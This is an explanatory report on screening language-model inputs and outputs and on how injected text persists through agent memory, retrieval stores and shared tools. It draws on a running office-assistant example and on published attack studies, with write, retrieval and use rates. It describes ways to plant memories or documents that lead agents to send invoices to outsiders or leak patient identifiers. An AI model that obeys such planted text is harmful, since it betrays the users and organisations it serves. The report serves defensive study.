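# Screening the inputs and outputs of language models, and containing injected text in memory, retrieval and tools

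## What passes in and out of a language model, and why both directions are screened

An application built on a large language model (LLM) sends text to the model and acts on the text that comes back. Developers can add a check at either end. An *input filter* examines text before the model reads it, whether it comes from a user, a document, a tool or saved memory. An *output filter* examines what the model produces, including replies to users, links, tool calls and writes to storage, before it takes effect. Both have become common mainly because of *prompt injection*, in which the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it only as information. If the application has a memory, a sentence from an email can be saved there and influence the model in a conversation weeks later, when the email is no longer part of the model's input.

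### The context window and what the application puts in it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its *context window* is all the text it can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, likens the window to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text on which the company trained the model. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message, every tool result, any attached documents and the descriptions of the available tools all count toward the window. Claude models' windows hold 200,000 or a million tokens, depending on the model.

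The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and a chatbot seems to follow a conversation only because each new request includes the earlier messages. Those messages and the tool results between them make up the *session history*. Some services store the history for the developer. OpenAI offers stored conversations, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a beta feature that keeps a thread for a few minutes after its last use. The developer then has less to resend, but the earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills chained responses for all of it at every turn. Anthropic's guide also mentions that a developer can write the assistant's earlier turns instead of using Claude's, and the model has no record of its own past to check them against.

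A model that reads a hostile email at the second turn therefore reads it again at every later turn, until the application cuts the history or replaces it with a summary (*compaction*).

A new session starts with an empty window. To carry anything across, the application needs *long-term memory*, which consists of facts, past experiences or procedures that it saves and supplies to the model later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one way to do this. The model can create or edit a file only by producing a request, which the application runs. In a later session, the model requests the file and the application returns its contents as a tool result. When the tool is on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else, so the model reads whatever is stored there early in the session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which covers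 the coding tool Claude Code, separates the instruction files that people write from the notes that the model writes for itself. The notes should concern a defender more, because possibly no person has read them.

### An office assistant

In this report's running example, a company gives its staff an assistant with access to a mailbox, a searchable document store (a *retrieval store*), long-term memory and a tool that sends email.

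| | Item | Where the text comes from, or where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | User message | The employee |
| Input | Fetched passage | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the store |
| Input | Tool result, such as the contents of the mailbox | Anyone who can send the employee an email |
| Input | Recalled memory | An earlier session, and whatever the model had read in it |
| Output | Reply | The employee's screen |
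| Output | Tool call, such as sending an email | The outside world |
| Output | Memory write | Later sessions |
| Output | Write to the document store | Any session that fetches the document, including a colleague's |

Suppose that on Monday the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence phrased like an office rule, saying that copies of invoices should go to a certain outside address. The assistant summarizes the mail accurately but also saves the rule as a note. On Thursday, in a new session, the employee asks it to send an invoice. The assistant loads its notes, follows the rule and sends a copy to the outside address.

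Nothing in Thursday's context window comes directly from the stranger. The note that the assistant output on Monday is now part of its input, and it looks like something the assistant learned while working.

### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct prompt injection*, the user puts the manipulative text in their own message. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates the indirect kind with a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, without needing any access to the system.

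*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early account of indirect prompt injection and demonstrates it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines. Until then, people discussing prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. In an indirect attack the user is usually the victim, and checking what the user types will find nothing wrong.

David C argues that nothing inside an LLM separates data from instructions the way parameterised queries do in a database. Developers use these queries to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. A parameterised query guarantees that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. Inside an LLM, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'": the model continues a single stream of text that includes the system prompt, email and user request.

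Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and which text came from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps track of those labels internally. They took neutral web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role markers, and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages from the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the right markers, at 83% with no markers, and at 85% with everything marked as user text. Style also outweighed the label in the case that matters for the office assistant. In one model, text written the way users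 write but marked as tool output registered as user text at 87.6% and as tool output at 9.3%.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this internal confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most.

In one of the same paper's agent tests, though, plain injections mostly failed. They succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, and that this will not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Models often tell instructions from data, but a defender can't count on them to do so for any particular email.

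It is less clear whether better models will close the gap. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture, explains that researchers measure this separation by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found that larger or better models did not separate the two more strongly, and conjectured that scale alone would not solve the problem. That evidence is dated, since the strongest model tested was GPT-4. The experiment also had to treat the system prompt as instructions and the user prompt as data, which is only roughly accurate.

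David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into acting for it, and reducing both the likelihood and the impact of a successful attack. Filters mostly reduce the likelihood, but an output filter that stops a harmful action also reduces the impact.

### What each filter misses

The stranger's sentence about invoices is hard to catch on input because it is ordinary office language. It doesn't mention the model or contain odd characters, and a real colleague might have written it. A list of forbidden phrases won't help either, because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase without limit. A company might also screen every word its employees type and still pass mail, fetched passages and recalled notes to the model unscreened. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source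 foundation for the financial industry, recommends filtering wherever information crosses a boundary, including user input, model output and data on its way into a retrieval store. For the store, the filtering is mainly meant to keep private information from an outside provider.

Screening outputs is attractive because an attack has to show itself in some effect. In *LLM Firewall Using Validator Agent for Prevention Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Podpora, Baranowski and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which one LLM agent drafts an answer from retrieved documents and a second, the validator, lets the draft through, modifies it or blocks it. They argue for this design but report no error rates. They also hold that the user's prompt and the retrieved text leave the validator unaffected, but the validator receives both along with the draft, so a hostile passage could influence it too.

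A validator that checks answers would have passed Monday's answer, because the summary was accurate. The damage came from a memory write that the employee never saw. An output filter also has to cover memory writes and tool calls, or it leaves open the route by which an attack lasts longest.

Even if a filter inspects Thursday's email, the email alone doesn't show whether the employee wanted the outsider copied in, since employees copy outsiders into emails all the time. Knowing that the rule came from a stranger would settle the matter, and that information was available on Monday, at the input. The two filters therefore have different evidence, which seems a better reason for having both than the general idea that two checks are better than one.

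### How much a second filter adds

The benefit of a second filter depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. In a hypothetical example, each filter alone misses 100 of 1,000 injection attempts. If the misses are independent, the second filter catches 90 of the 100 attempts that get past the first, and 10 get through. If both filters miss the same attempts, all 100 get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

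P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between misses (illustrative) | Attempts that pass both filters, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.4 | 46 |
| 1 (same blind spot) | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second filter still stops more than half of what the first let through, but over four times as many attempts get past both filters as would if their misses were independent. With unequal miss rates, say 20% and 10%, the pair misses at most 10%, because it can't miss more than the better filter does alone.

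Adding filters also increases false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes the combined false alarm rate as the chance that at least one filter blocks harmless traffic. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless traffic and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 4% of it.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on agents' tool calls miss the same actions, using 560 actions that should be blocked. A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

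The judges' overlap is partly due to some cases being hard for all of them. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two other causes. Filters built on the same model family tend to fail on the same input, and filters that can't parse a language, such as transliterated Telugu, all fail on it. The validator of Podpora and colleagues seems exposed to the first problem because it runs on the same base model as the agent it checks.

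Yang also found that a filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack of filters. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, under a stricter count that also treats cases passed to a human as misses. But when the improved rules were combined with three judges, they caught nothing that the original rules hadn't.

These numbers should be read with caution, because all of Yang's checks read the same proposed action, whereas an input filter and an output filter read different texts at different moments. Yang's tests also had no attacker adapting to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can word an attack to avoid them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from outside their usual domain. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who tested safeguards against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety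 rules), found that estimates combined from separate measurements were too low wherever the data were precise enough to tell. A developer who wants to know what a pair of filters misses therefore has to test them together. Still, Yang's result favours combining different kinds of checks for the office assistant, such as an LLM-based classifier on incoming mail and a fixed rule about who may receive an invoice.

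### Ingress, egress and the limits of the comparison

Input and output filters are also called *ingress* and *egress* filters. The terms come from network security, where ingress filtering checks traffic entering a network and egress filtering checks traffic leaving it. A firewall can do this quickly and predictably because packets have fixed fields for the source address, destination and port, which rules can refer to.

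*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, January 2026) applies the idea to language models. The proposed firewall routes user messages, replies and tool traffic through one enforcement point, which can block a request, redact part of it, redirect it to a safe response or raise an alert. Three of its five layers (network, access and syntax) do conventional work such as limiting request rates, checking permissions and validating formats. The semantic layer checks for attacks in the meaning of a single message, and the context layer checks for attacks that build up over a conversation. All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, which sells an AI gateway, and the paper reports no measurements.

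The firewall's position matters more in this design than the diagram of layers suggests. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues allow it to sit in front of the application, or between the application and the model and its tools. A firewall placed only in front of the application would inspect Monday's request and summary but not the memory write, which it could also inspect from the second position.

The comparison with networks fails at the layers that deal with meaning. An email has a sender field but no field that marks whether a sentence in the body is an instruction, and the same sentence can be harmless in one message and an attack in another. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues expect that the context layer will often need another language model to read the history, which reintroduces the weakness the layer is meant to guard against. Today's language models take instructions through the same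 channel as the text they read, as telephone switches once took control signals through the same line as callers' voices, so that callers could control the switches by whistling. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the fix was a 1980s standard that moved control signals to a separate channel, where whistling could not affect them.

Inputs and outputs are also harder to separate for a language model than for a network. A packet that leaves a network stays outside unless someone sends it back. The assistant's note leaves the model on Monday and returns as input on Thursday from the company's own storage, so a filter that treats internal sources as safe would let it through.

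## How injected text is written into memory and acts in later sessions

The office assistant sent an invoice to a stranger on Thursday because of a note it had written on Monday. This required three failures in a row: the assistant saved the stranger's rule, the application put the note back into the context window in a later session, and the model acted on it. A defender can intervene at any of these points, so it helps to know how often each failure happens.

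The *write rate* is the share of attempts that get the attacker's content into storage, where it is called a *planted entry*. The *retrieval rate* is the share of planted entries that the application fetches in a later session. The *use rate* is the share of fetched entries that change what the model says or does. The *action rate* is the share of whole attack runs that end in the harmful action. Researchers have used "attack success rate" for more than one of these, so two figures with that name may measure different things.

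### Four routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent writes to long-term memory. They differ in what triggers the write and who decides the content.

| Route | Trigger | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | Whoever wrote that text |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt about what to save | The model, interpreting the rule |
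| Compaction | The session history reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The model, following the instructions for the summary |
| Finished task | A task that was new, succeeded, recovered from an error or drew a correction from the user | The model, which judges that the task is worth turning into a procedure |

On the first route, the stranger's email would contain an instruction for the assistant to remember an address for invoices. The employee never asked the assistant to save anything, but the model can treat the stranger's request as the employee's and store the address exactly as the stranger gave it.

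The assistant saved Monday's note because its developers had given it a standing instruction to keep useful information about how the office works. A rule about invoices sounded useful, so the stranger didn't need to mention memory.

Compaction would matter if the employee worked through a long mailbox in one sitting, because some agents save the resulting summary to long-term memory. According to Dash and colleagues, the instructions for these summaries typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so the stranger's rule can appear in the summary alongside the employee's own decisions. A rule repeated in several emails is more likely to stay in the summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Incoming mail also counts toward the size limit, so an attacker can trigger compaction by sending a long email.

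The injected text would take the last route into memory on Thursday. The assistant has sent the invoice, with the extra copy, and nothing went wrong, so it saves these steps as its procedure for sending invoices. The outside address is now in both Monday's note and the procedure, so deleting the note won't remove it from the procedure. Dash and colleagues consider procedures a more serious target than facts because the agent carries out procedures step by step, whereas facts only inform its reasoning.

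Blocking every request to save something closes only one of the four routes into memory, the explicit instruction. On the other three, the model chooses what to keep.

### Why a false fact is harder to stop than a command

An explicit command uses a verb such as "remember" or "save" and addresses the assistant. A filter can look for these signs, and a developer can tell the model to ignore commands that arrive by email.

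Neither measure does much against a plausible false fact. The stranger's sentence about invoices contains no order to save anything, so a model that ignored every command in the mailbox could still store it, because the developer told it to store useful information. Dash and colleagues call attacks like this "weak-signal" attacks, and the prompt-injection detectors they tested caught fewer of them than of explicit ones.

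Only the rule's origin shows that it was injected. If the assistant saves the rule without its *provenance*, a record of where it came from, a later check of the note will find only an ordinary sentence about invoices.

### How often agents store planted text and act on it later

To measure this, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves reading planted text, for example in a file or an email. After the session, an LLM judge checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a request on a related subject, and the researchers check whether the response reflects the planted entry.

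The benchmark was run on two agents: OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Hermes, a Nous Research agent that writes procedures for itself. Both used GPT-OSS-120B with default prompts and memory settings.

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the write rate. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of written entries that affect the follow-up session, so it combines retrieval with use. If an entry has no effect, the agent may not have retrieved it, or may have retrieved it and ignored it.

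On average, OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34.25% of cases, and 17.40% of the stored entries carried over into the later session. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. The table shows the product of the two rates for each class of attack.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw: written | carried over | both | Hermes: written | carried over | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
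| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Repetition ahead of compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
| Extra step in a new procedure | not applicable | | | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |

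OpenClaw wrote 18.25% of explicit commands to memory, and 44.23% of those took effect later, so about 8% of all attempts (0.1825 × 0.4423) passed both stages. Hermes wrote 42.67% to memory, and 86.33% of those took effect later, so about 37% passed both. Multiplying the rates is exact because the second rate covers only the commands that were written to memory.

The rate at which an agent stores injected text can be a poor guide to how often that text affects later sessions. OpenClaw stored the commands that wait for the user's agreement almost four times as often as the immediate ones, yet the two affected later sessions about equally often. Whether the text contains a command also doesn't determine whether an agent will store it. OpenClaw almost never stored plausible false facts, but it stored invented records of past tasks, which also contain no command, more often than explicit commands.

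Since both agents ran the same model, the gap must come from how they are built. Hermes has a looser policy about what to keep, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, which a single long email could exceed. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A fact planted there is therefore in the model's context whatever the employee asks about, and its carry-over rate probably comes close to measuring how often the model uses a fact it has already been given. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so a planted fact has to be retrieved before the model can use it.

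This explanation is convincing, but Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents rather than changing one setting at a time. So their results don't show how much Hermes would gain from a stricter write policy alone, or from loading its memory less freely.

The absolute rates call for more caution than the gap. They come from one open-weight model that is well behind today's best. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the agent received the planted text as a labelled block in its prompt, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The follow-up request also always concerned the same subject as the planted entry, which favours the attacker.

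### Writing, retrieval and use measured separately

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study an attack they call *sleeper memory poisoning*, because a planted entry can lie dormant until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker controls only content that the assistant reads, such as a document or web page, and plays no part in the later conversation. They tested both related and unrelated follow-up requests, and measured retrieval of the entry separately from its use.

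The researchers tried to plant 700 false memories in six models. Of these, 500 were meant to influence what the assistant says, for example by recording that the user prefers some brand. The other 200 were meant to influence how an agent uses its tools.

They compared two memory designs. In one, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool, as the office assistant does. In the other, a second model, the external memory manager, reads the user's request and the assistant's reply and picks out what to save. This manager never sees the document, so it can save planted content only if that content appears in the reply. If Monday's summary left out the stranger's rule, the manager could not have saved it.

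| Write rate | Conversation: own tool | Conversation: manager | Agent actions: own tool | Agent actions: manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

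The manager lowered the write rate for every model, but the size of the reduction depends on which model is the manager. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five different managers, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The figures in the table come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a more selective manager could lower the write rate much further.

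These rates also reflect a strong attack that the researchers had refined. A cruder attack from earlier work planted conversational memories in under 5% of attempts on the two GPT models when they saved their own memories, but in 62 to 79% on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. The researchers also repeated 25 attacks by hand in the public web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked in each. Because they picked attacks that had already succeeded, this doesn't measure how often attacks write to memory, but it shows that the results weren't an artefact of the test set-up.

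To test the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed planted memories with harmless ones and opened a new session. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory and half were not. The ranges below cover all six models when an LLM chose which memories to fetch.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval rate, conversation | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Use rate, conversation | 42–85% | 0–6% |
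| Retrieval rate, agent tasks | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Use rate, agent tasks | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A memory related to the user's request looks like helpful background, such as a preference or an office routine, and the model can follow it while still doing what the user asked. Thursday's request to send an invoice was the kind that would trigger the stranger's rule, whereas a request to book a meeting room probably would not have.

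An unrelated request can still retrieve a planted memory, depending on how the application fetches memories. Many applications compare *embeddings*, numerical representations of meaning, and return a fixed number of the closest entries, however weak the match. When the researchers used this method to fetch five memories from a pool of 40 to 60, the planted agent instructions came back for 98 to 99% of unrelated requests, because they resembled agent tasks in general closely enough to rank near the top. Planted conversational memories came back for 3 to 6% of unrelated requests when the application fetched five memories and 34 to 44% when it fetched fifteen.

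In its most quoted result, *Hidden in Memory* reports that planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of agent tests. By the full paper's definitions, this is a share of fetched entries, measured on related requests. The conference abstract presents it as a share of successful injections, which would include entries that were never fetched.

### Multiplying the stages

To estimate the action rate, multiply the three rates. For GPT-5.5 with an external manager, on agent tasks with a related later request,

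46.5% written × 96% retrieved × 79% used ≈ 35%

An appendix to the study gives the retrieval rate as 98%, which would raise the result to 36%.

The study's end-to-end table gives 65.0% for the same model and kind of request. Nearly all of the difference from the 35% estimate comes from the write rate, which is 79.0% in the table. That is much closer to GPT-5.5's rate when it saved its own memories (91.5%) than to its rate when a manager saved them (46.5%). In the table, "external memory manager" means the component that chooses which memories to fetch, so the model seems to have written the memories and a manager retrieved them. Replacing 46.5% with 91.5% in the estimate gives 69%, close to the table's 65.0%. If a manager also writes the memories, 35% is the better estimate.

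Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the entries a model writes to memory are no more or less dangerous than the rest. That may be wrong for a cautious model. In the end-to-end table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 3 of 100 planted agent instructions that had a related later request, but it retrieved and used all three, compared with a use rate of 60% in the separate test. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but an entry that looks harmless enough for a careful model to write may also look harmless enough for it to use.

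The same table shows where the choice of retrieval method matters. These are the action rates for GPT-5.5 on agent tasks:

| How the application fetches memories | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM selects them | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Embedding search (partly estimated) | 65.8% | 10.0% |
| Every memory goes into the context window | 62.0% | 11.0% |

The method makes almost no difference when the request is related, so careful selection mainly keeps planted entries out of unrelated sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues also say that OpenClaw loads every memory, which contradicts Dash and colleagues' account. The two teams may have examined different versions or settings, so developers should check how their own installation behaves.

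All these averages cover several kinds of harm. The stranger's rule, which would have the office assistant send invoices to an outsider, is a case of data exfiltration. It would be harder to plant than most malicious memories, but more likely to work once planted. When an external manager saved the memories, attempts to plant exfiltration memories in GPT-5.5 succeeded 7 times out of 90, compared with 35 out of 100 for memories meant to sabotage operations. Both counts include attempts with the cruder attack, which rarely worked on this model. Once the memory was in context, GPT-5.5 acted on exfiltration 51.1% of the time and on sabotage 42.0% of the time.

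### What existing memories change

Some of the highest published success rates come from an attack called MINJA. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. In one test, the agent answers questions about hospital records. The attacker's questions lead it to save examples in which it looks up one patient's data under another patient's number. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those examples, follows them and returns the other patient's data.

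Averaged over three types of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended record, and the "attack success rate" was 76.8%. The 98.2% is essentially a write rate. The 76.8% is the share of later queries about the victim that the agent answered with the attacker's reasoning, whether or not the earlier writes had worked. It is closest to an action rate, but it counts later queries, made after 10 or 15 attack queries, rather than whole attack runs. It is not comparable to the 66.67% that Hermes scored on MPBench, where "attack success rate" means the write rate.

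The memories in these tests started out empty or with four harmless records, then took in 30 to 50 harmless queries alongside the attacker's. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries. Raising it from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second set. For a shopping agent, the rate barely changed. They suspect that queries in the first set are short and similar, so harmless records compete more strongly with the planted ones.

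*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the hospital attack and found a much larger drop in its success rate. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

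The agent fetches only three records per question, and on GPT-4o-mini the legitimate records seem to have taken places that planted ones would otherwise have filled. Sunil and colleagues report this as a fall in the injection rate from 100% to 26.67%, but they explain the fall by which records the agent selects, so their injection rate appears to include retrieval. On Llama, the injection rate stayed at almost 100% and the attack still failed, apparently because the model copied the correct examples in its prompt.

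These results don't overturn the earlier ones. Sunil and colleagues tested a single pair of patients and two small models. They used two attack queries, compared with Dong and colleagues' fifteen, although they found no significant difference when they used up to four. Sunil and colleagues' agent judged similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues' agents compared embeddings. The two studies agree that the success rate measured on an almost empty memory can be far higher than the rate for an agent that has been in use for months.

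Legitimate memories do little to stop a planted entry from being written. Pulipaka and colleagues found that, for most models, existing memories barely changed the write rate. Legitimate memories compete with the planted entry later, when the application fetches memories and the model decides which to follow, and only if they cover the same subject. If an office assistant has 500 notes and none mention invoices, none of them contradict a stranger's planted rule about them. One legitimate note saying who receives invoices might help more than the other 500. If an agent loads its entire memory, legitimate notes can't crowd out the planted entry.

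Other attacks depend on conditions that may not hold in a real system. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

### Delayed and gradual effects

Some injected text doesn't act immediately, even in the session where it arrives. In one MPBench class, the injected instruction is to save something only after the user says yes to an ordinary question. Because the write follows the user's reply, anyone reading the log could think the user had approved it. Hermes stored 76% of these entries, and 92.76% of those stored took effect later.

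A planted entry that fails to act usually stays in memory without the user being told. In the sleeper study's agent tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro left the planted memory unused in 94 cases and openly refused to follow it in only one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of 134. If the employee spends a month asking about calendars and travel, the assistant may behave normally until the next invoice, so a run of normal sessions is weak evidence that the memory contains no planted entries.

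Procedures can get worse with use because Hermes revises them after running them and treats any step that finished without an error as sound. Sending a copy of an invoice to an outside address never produces an error, so Hermes would treat that step as sound after each run. Later steps might come to rely on it, for instance by recording that the copy was sent. Dash and colleagues infer this from Hermes's design. They tested only one follow-up session per case, so they did not measure how far a procedure drifts over dozens of runs.

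An attacker can also split an attack across several memory entries. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack on agents that learn from experience, in which every task and every stored experience looks harmless on its own. In an office, for example, one note might say that the company's accountants have a new address, and another, saved weeks later, that the accountants receive a copy of each invoice. A reviewer who reads one note at a time would have no reason to reject either.

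## How injected text spreads through retrieval stores, shared memory and tools

So far, the stranger's rule about invoices has affected only the employee who received the email. But the office assistant can also write to a document store that the whole company searches and send email to anyone, so the rule can reach colleagues the stranger never emailed.

### From an attachment to a colleague's assistant

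Suppose the stranger sends the rule as an attached billing guide, and the employee files it in the document store. Weeks later, a colleague asks their own assistant how to send an invoice. The assistant fetches a passage from the guide and saves the rule as a note. It follows the note on the next invoice, copying in the outside address, and records what it did in a ticket, which the finance department's assistant then reads.

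| Hop | What the application copies | What it can lose about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Document to retrieval index | The text, cut into passages | Who supplied the document, and what surrounded the passage |
| Passage to summary or memory | The model's paraphrase | Which parts came from the document and which from the employee |
| Memory to tool call | A single value, such as the address in the copy field | Which note supplied the value |
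| Tool call to file, email or ticket | Text under the assistant's or the employee's name | That an outsider wrote any of it |

An application can keep track of where the text came from only if it records the source at every step, since the copied text rarely shows it. The rule also looks more trustworthy as it moves from a stranger's attachment into the company's own ticket system.

### Why a few passages can dominate a subject

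In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), an application gives the model passages from a searchable store along with the user's question. The search commonly compares embeddings, as many memory systems do, and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the question's:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The application fetches the k passages with the highest scores.

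A planted passage competes only with passages on the same subject, however large the store is. If a store of a million passages has three about sending invoices, an attacker needs to outrank only those three. Genuine documents are also at a disadvantage because their authors wrote them for readers, whereas an attacker can write a passage to match a question employees are likely to ask.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting five texts per target question in a database of millions made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. These experiments normally retrieve five texts per question (k = 5), so the planted texts can fill every place and leave the model with nothing to contradict them. The 90% figure reflects both how often the planted texts were retrieved and how often the model then gave the attacker's answer. It excludes the write rate, which is how often an attacker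 manages to put texts into the database, because the experiment assumed that the attacker could do so.

*AgentPoison* (2024) extended the idea to agents that drive cars, answer questions and work with health records. The attack planted entries designed to be retrieved when a later request contained a trigger. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned and almost no effect on ordinary requests. So few entries can be enough because their share of the passages fetched matters much more than their share of the whole store.

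Later work reduced the number of texts an attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks. A single text can fill only one of the five retrieved places, so the attack works only if the model favors that text over the genuine passages.

Researchers still use PoisonedRAG's attack as a test, and *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, ran it against six models. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) examines how a planted text can fail even after the application has found it. Many applications cut documents into short chunks, which can separate the false claim from the wording that matches the question. They may then use a second model to rerank the results. An attack's success rate in a simple search over whole texts may not hold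 for these applications.

### Loss of origin in a shared store

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed planted documents through a store that three agents shared. The first agent looked up policies, the second summarised what they required and the third wrote a report. The store also held 90 genuine background documents, and each search returned the three closest matches. The attacker could only upload a document, which looked like a compliance policy and led the agents to include customer numbers or patient identifiers that the rules barred from reports.

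Ahad and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The attacker uploads the document, and the safety classifiers pass it.
2. The store saves it without a label for its origin, so it has the same standing as the genuine policies.
3. The agents fetch it in later sessions.
4. The agents follow it as policy, and the session log contains no trace of who uploaded it.

By their account, three widely used agent frameworks (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) keep no origin label by default.

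Of 70 planted documents, 65 had a measurable effect and passed the two classifiers that Ahad and colleagues treated as decisive. Those 65 raised the share of outputs containing a prohibited identifier by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. In 59 of these cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. The size of the harm is less certain because it depends on the counting method. An LLM judge found the identifier in 87.7% of outputs, but a literal text search found it in only 19.5%.

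The agents' reports also went back into the store, where later sessions could fetch them. Ahad and colleagues simulated 20 sessions with 14 of the most effective documents. The share of outputs free of the identifier fell to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. But in more than half of the runs, the agents adopted the false policy immediately, so the original document probably caused most of the harm, rather than the copies.

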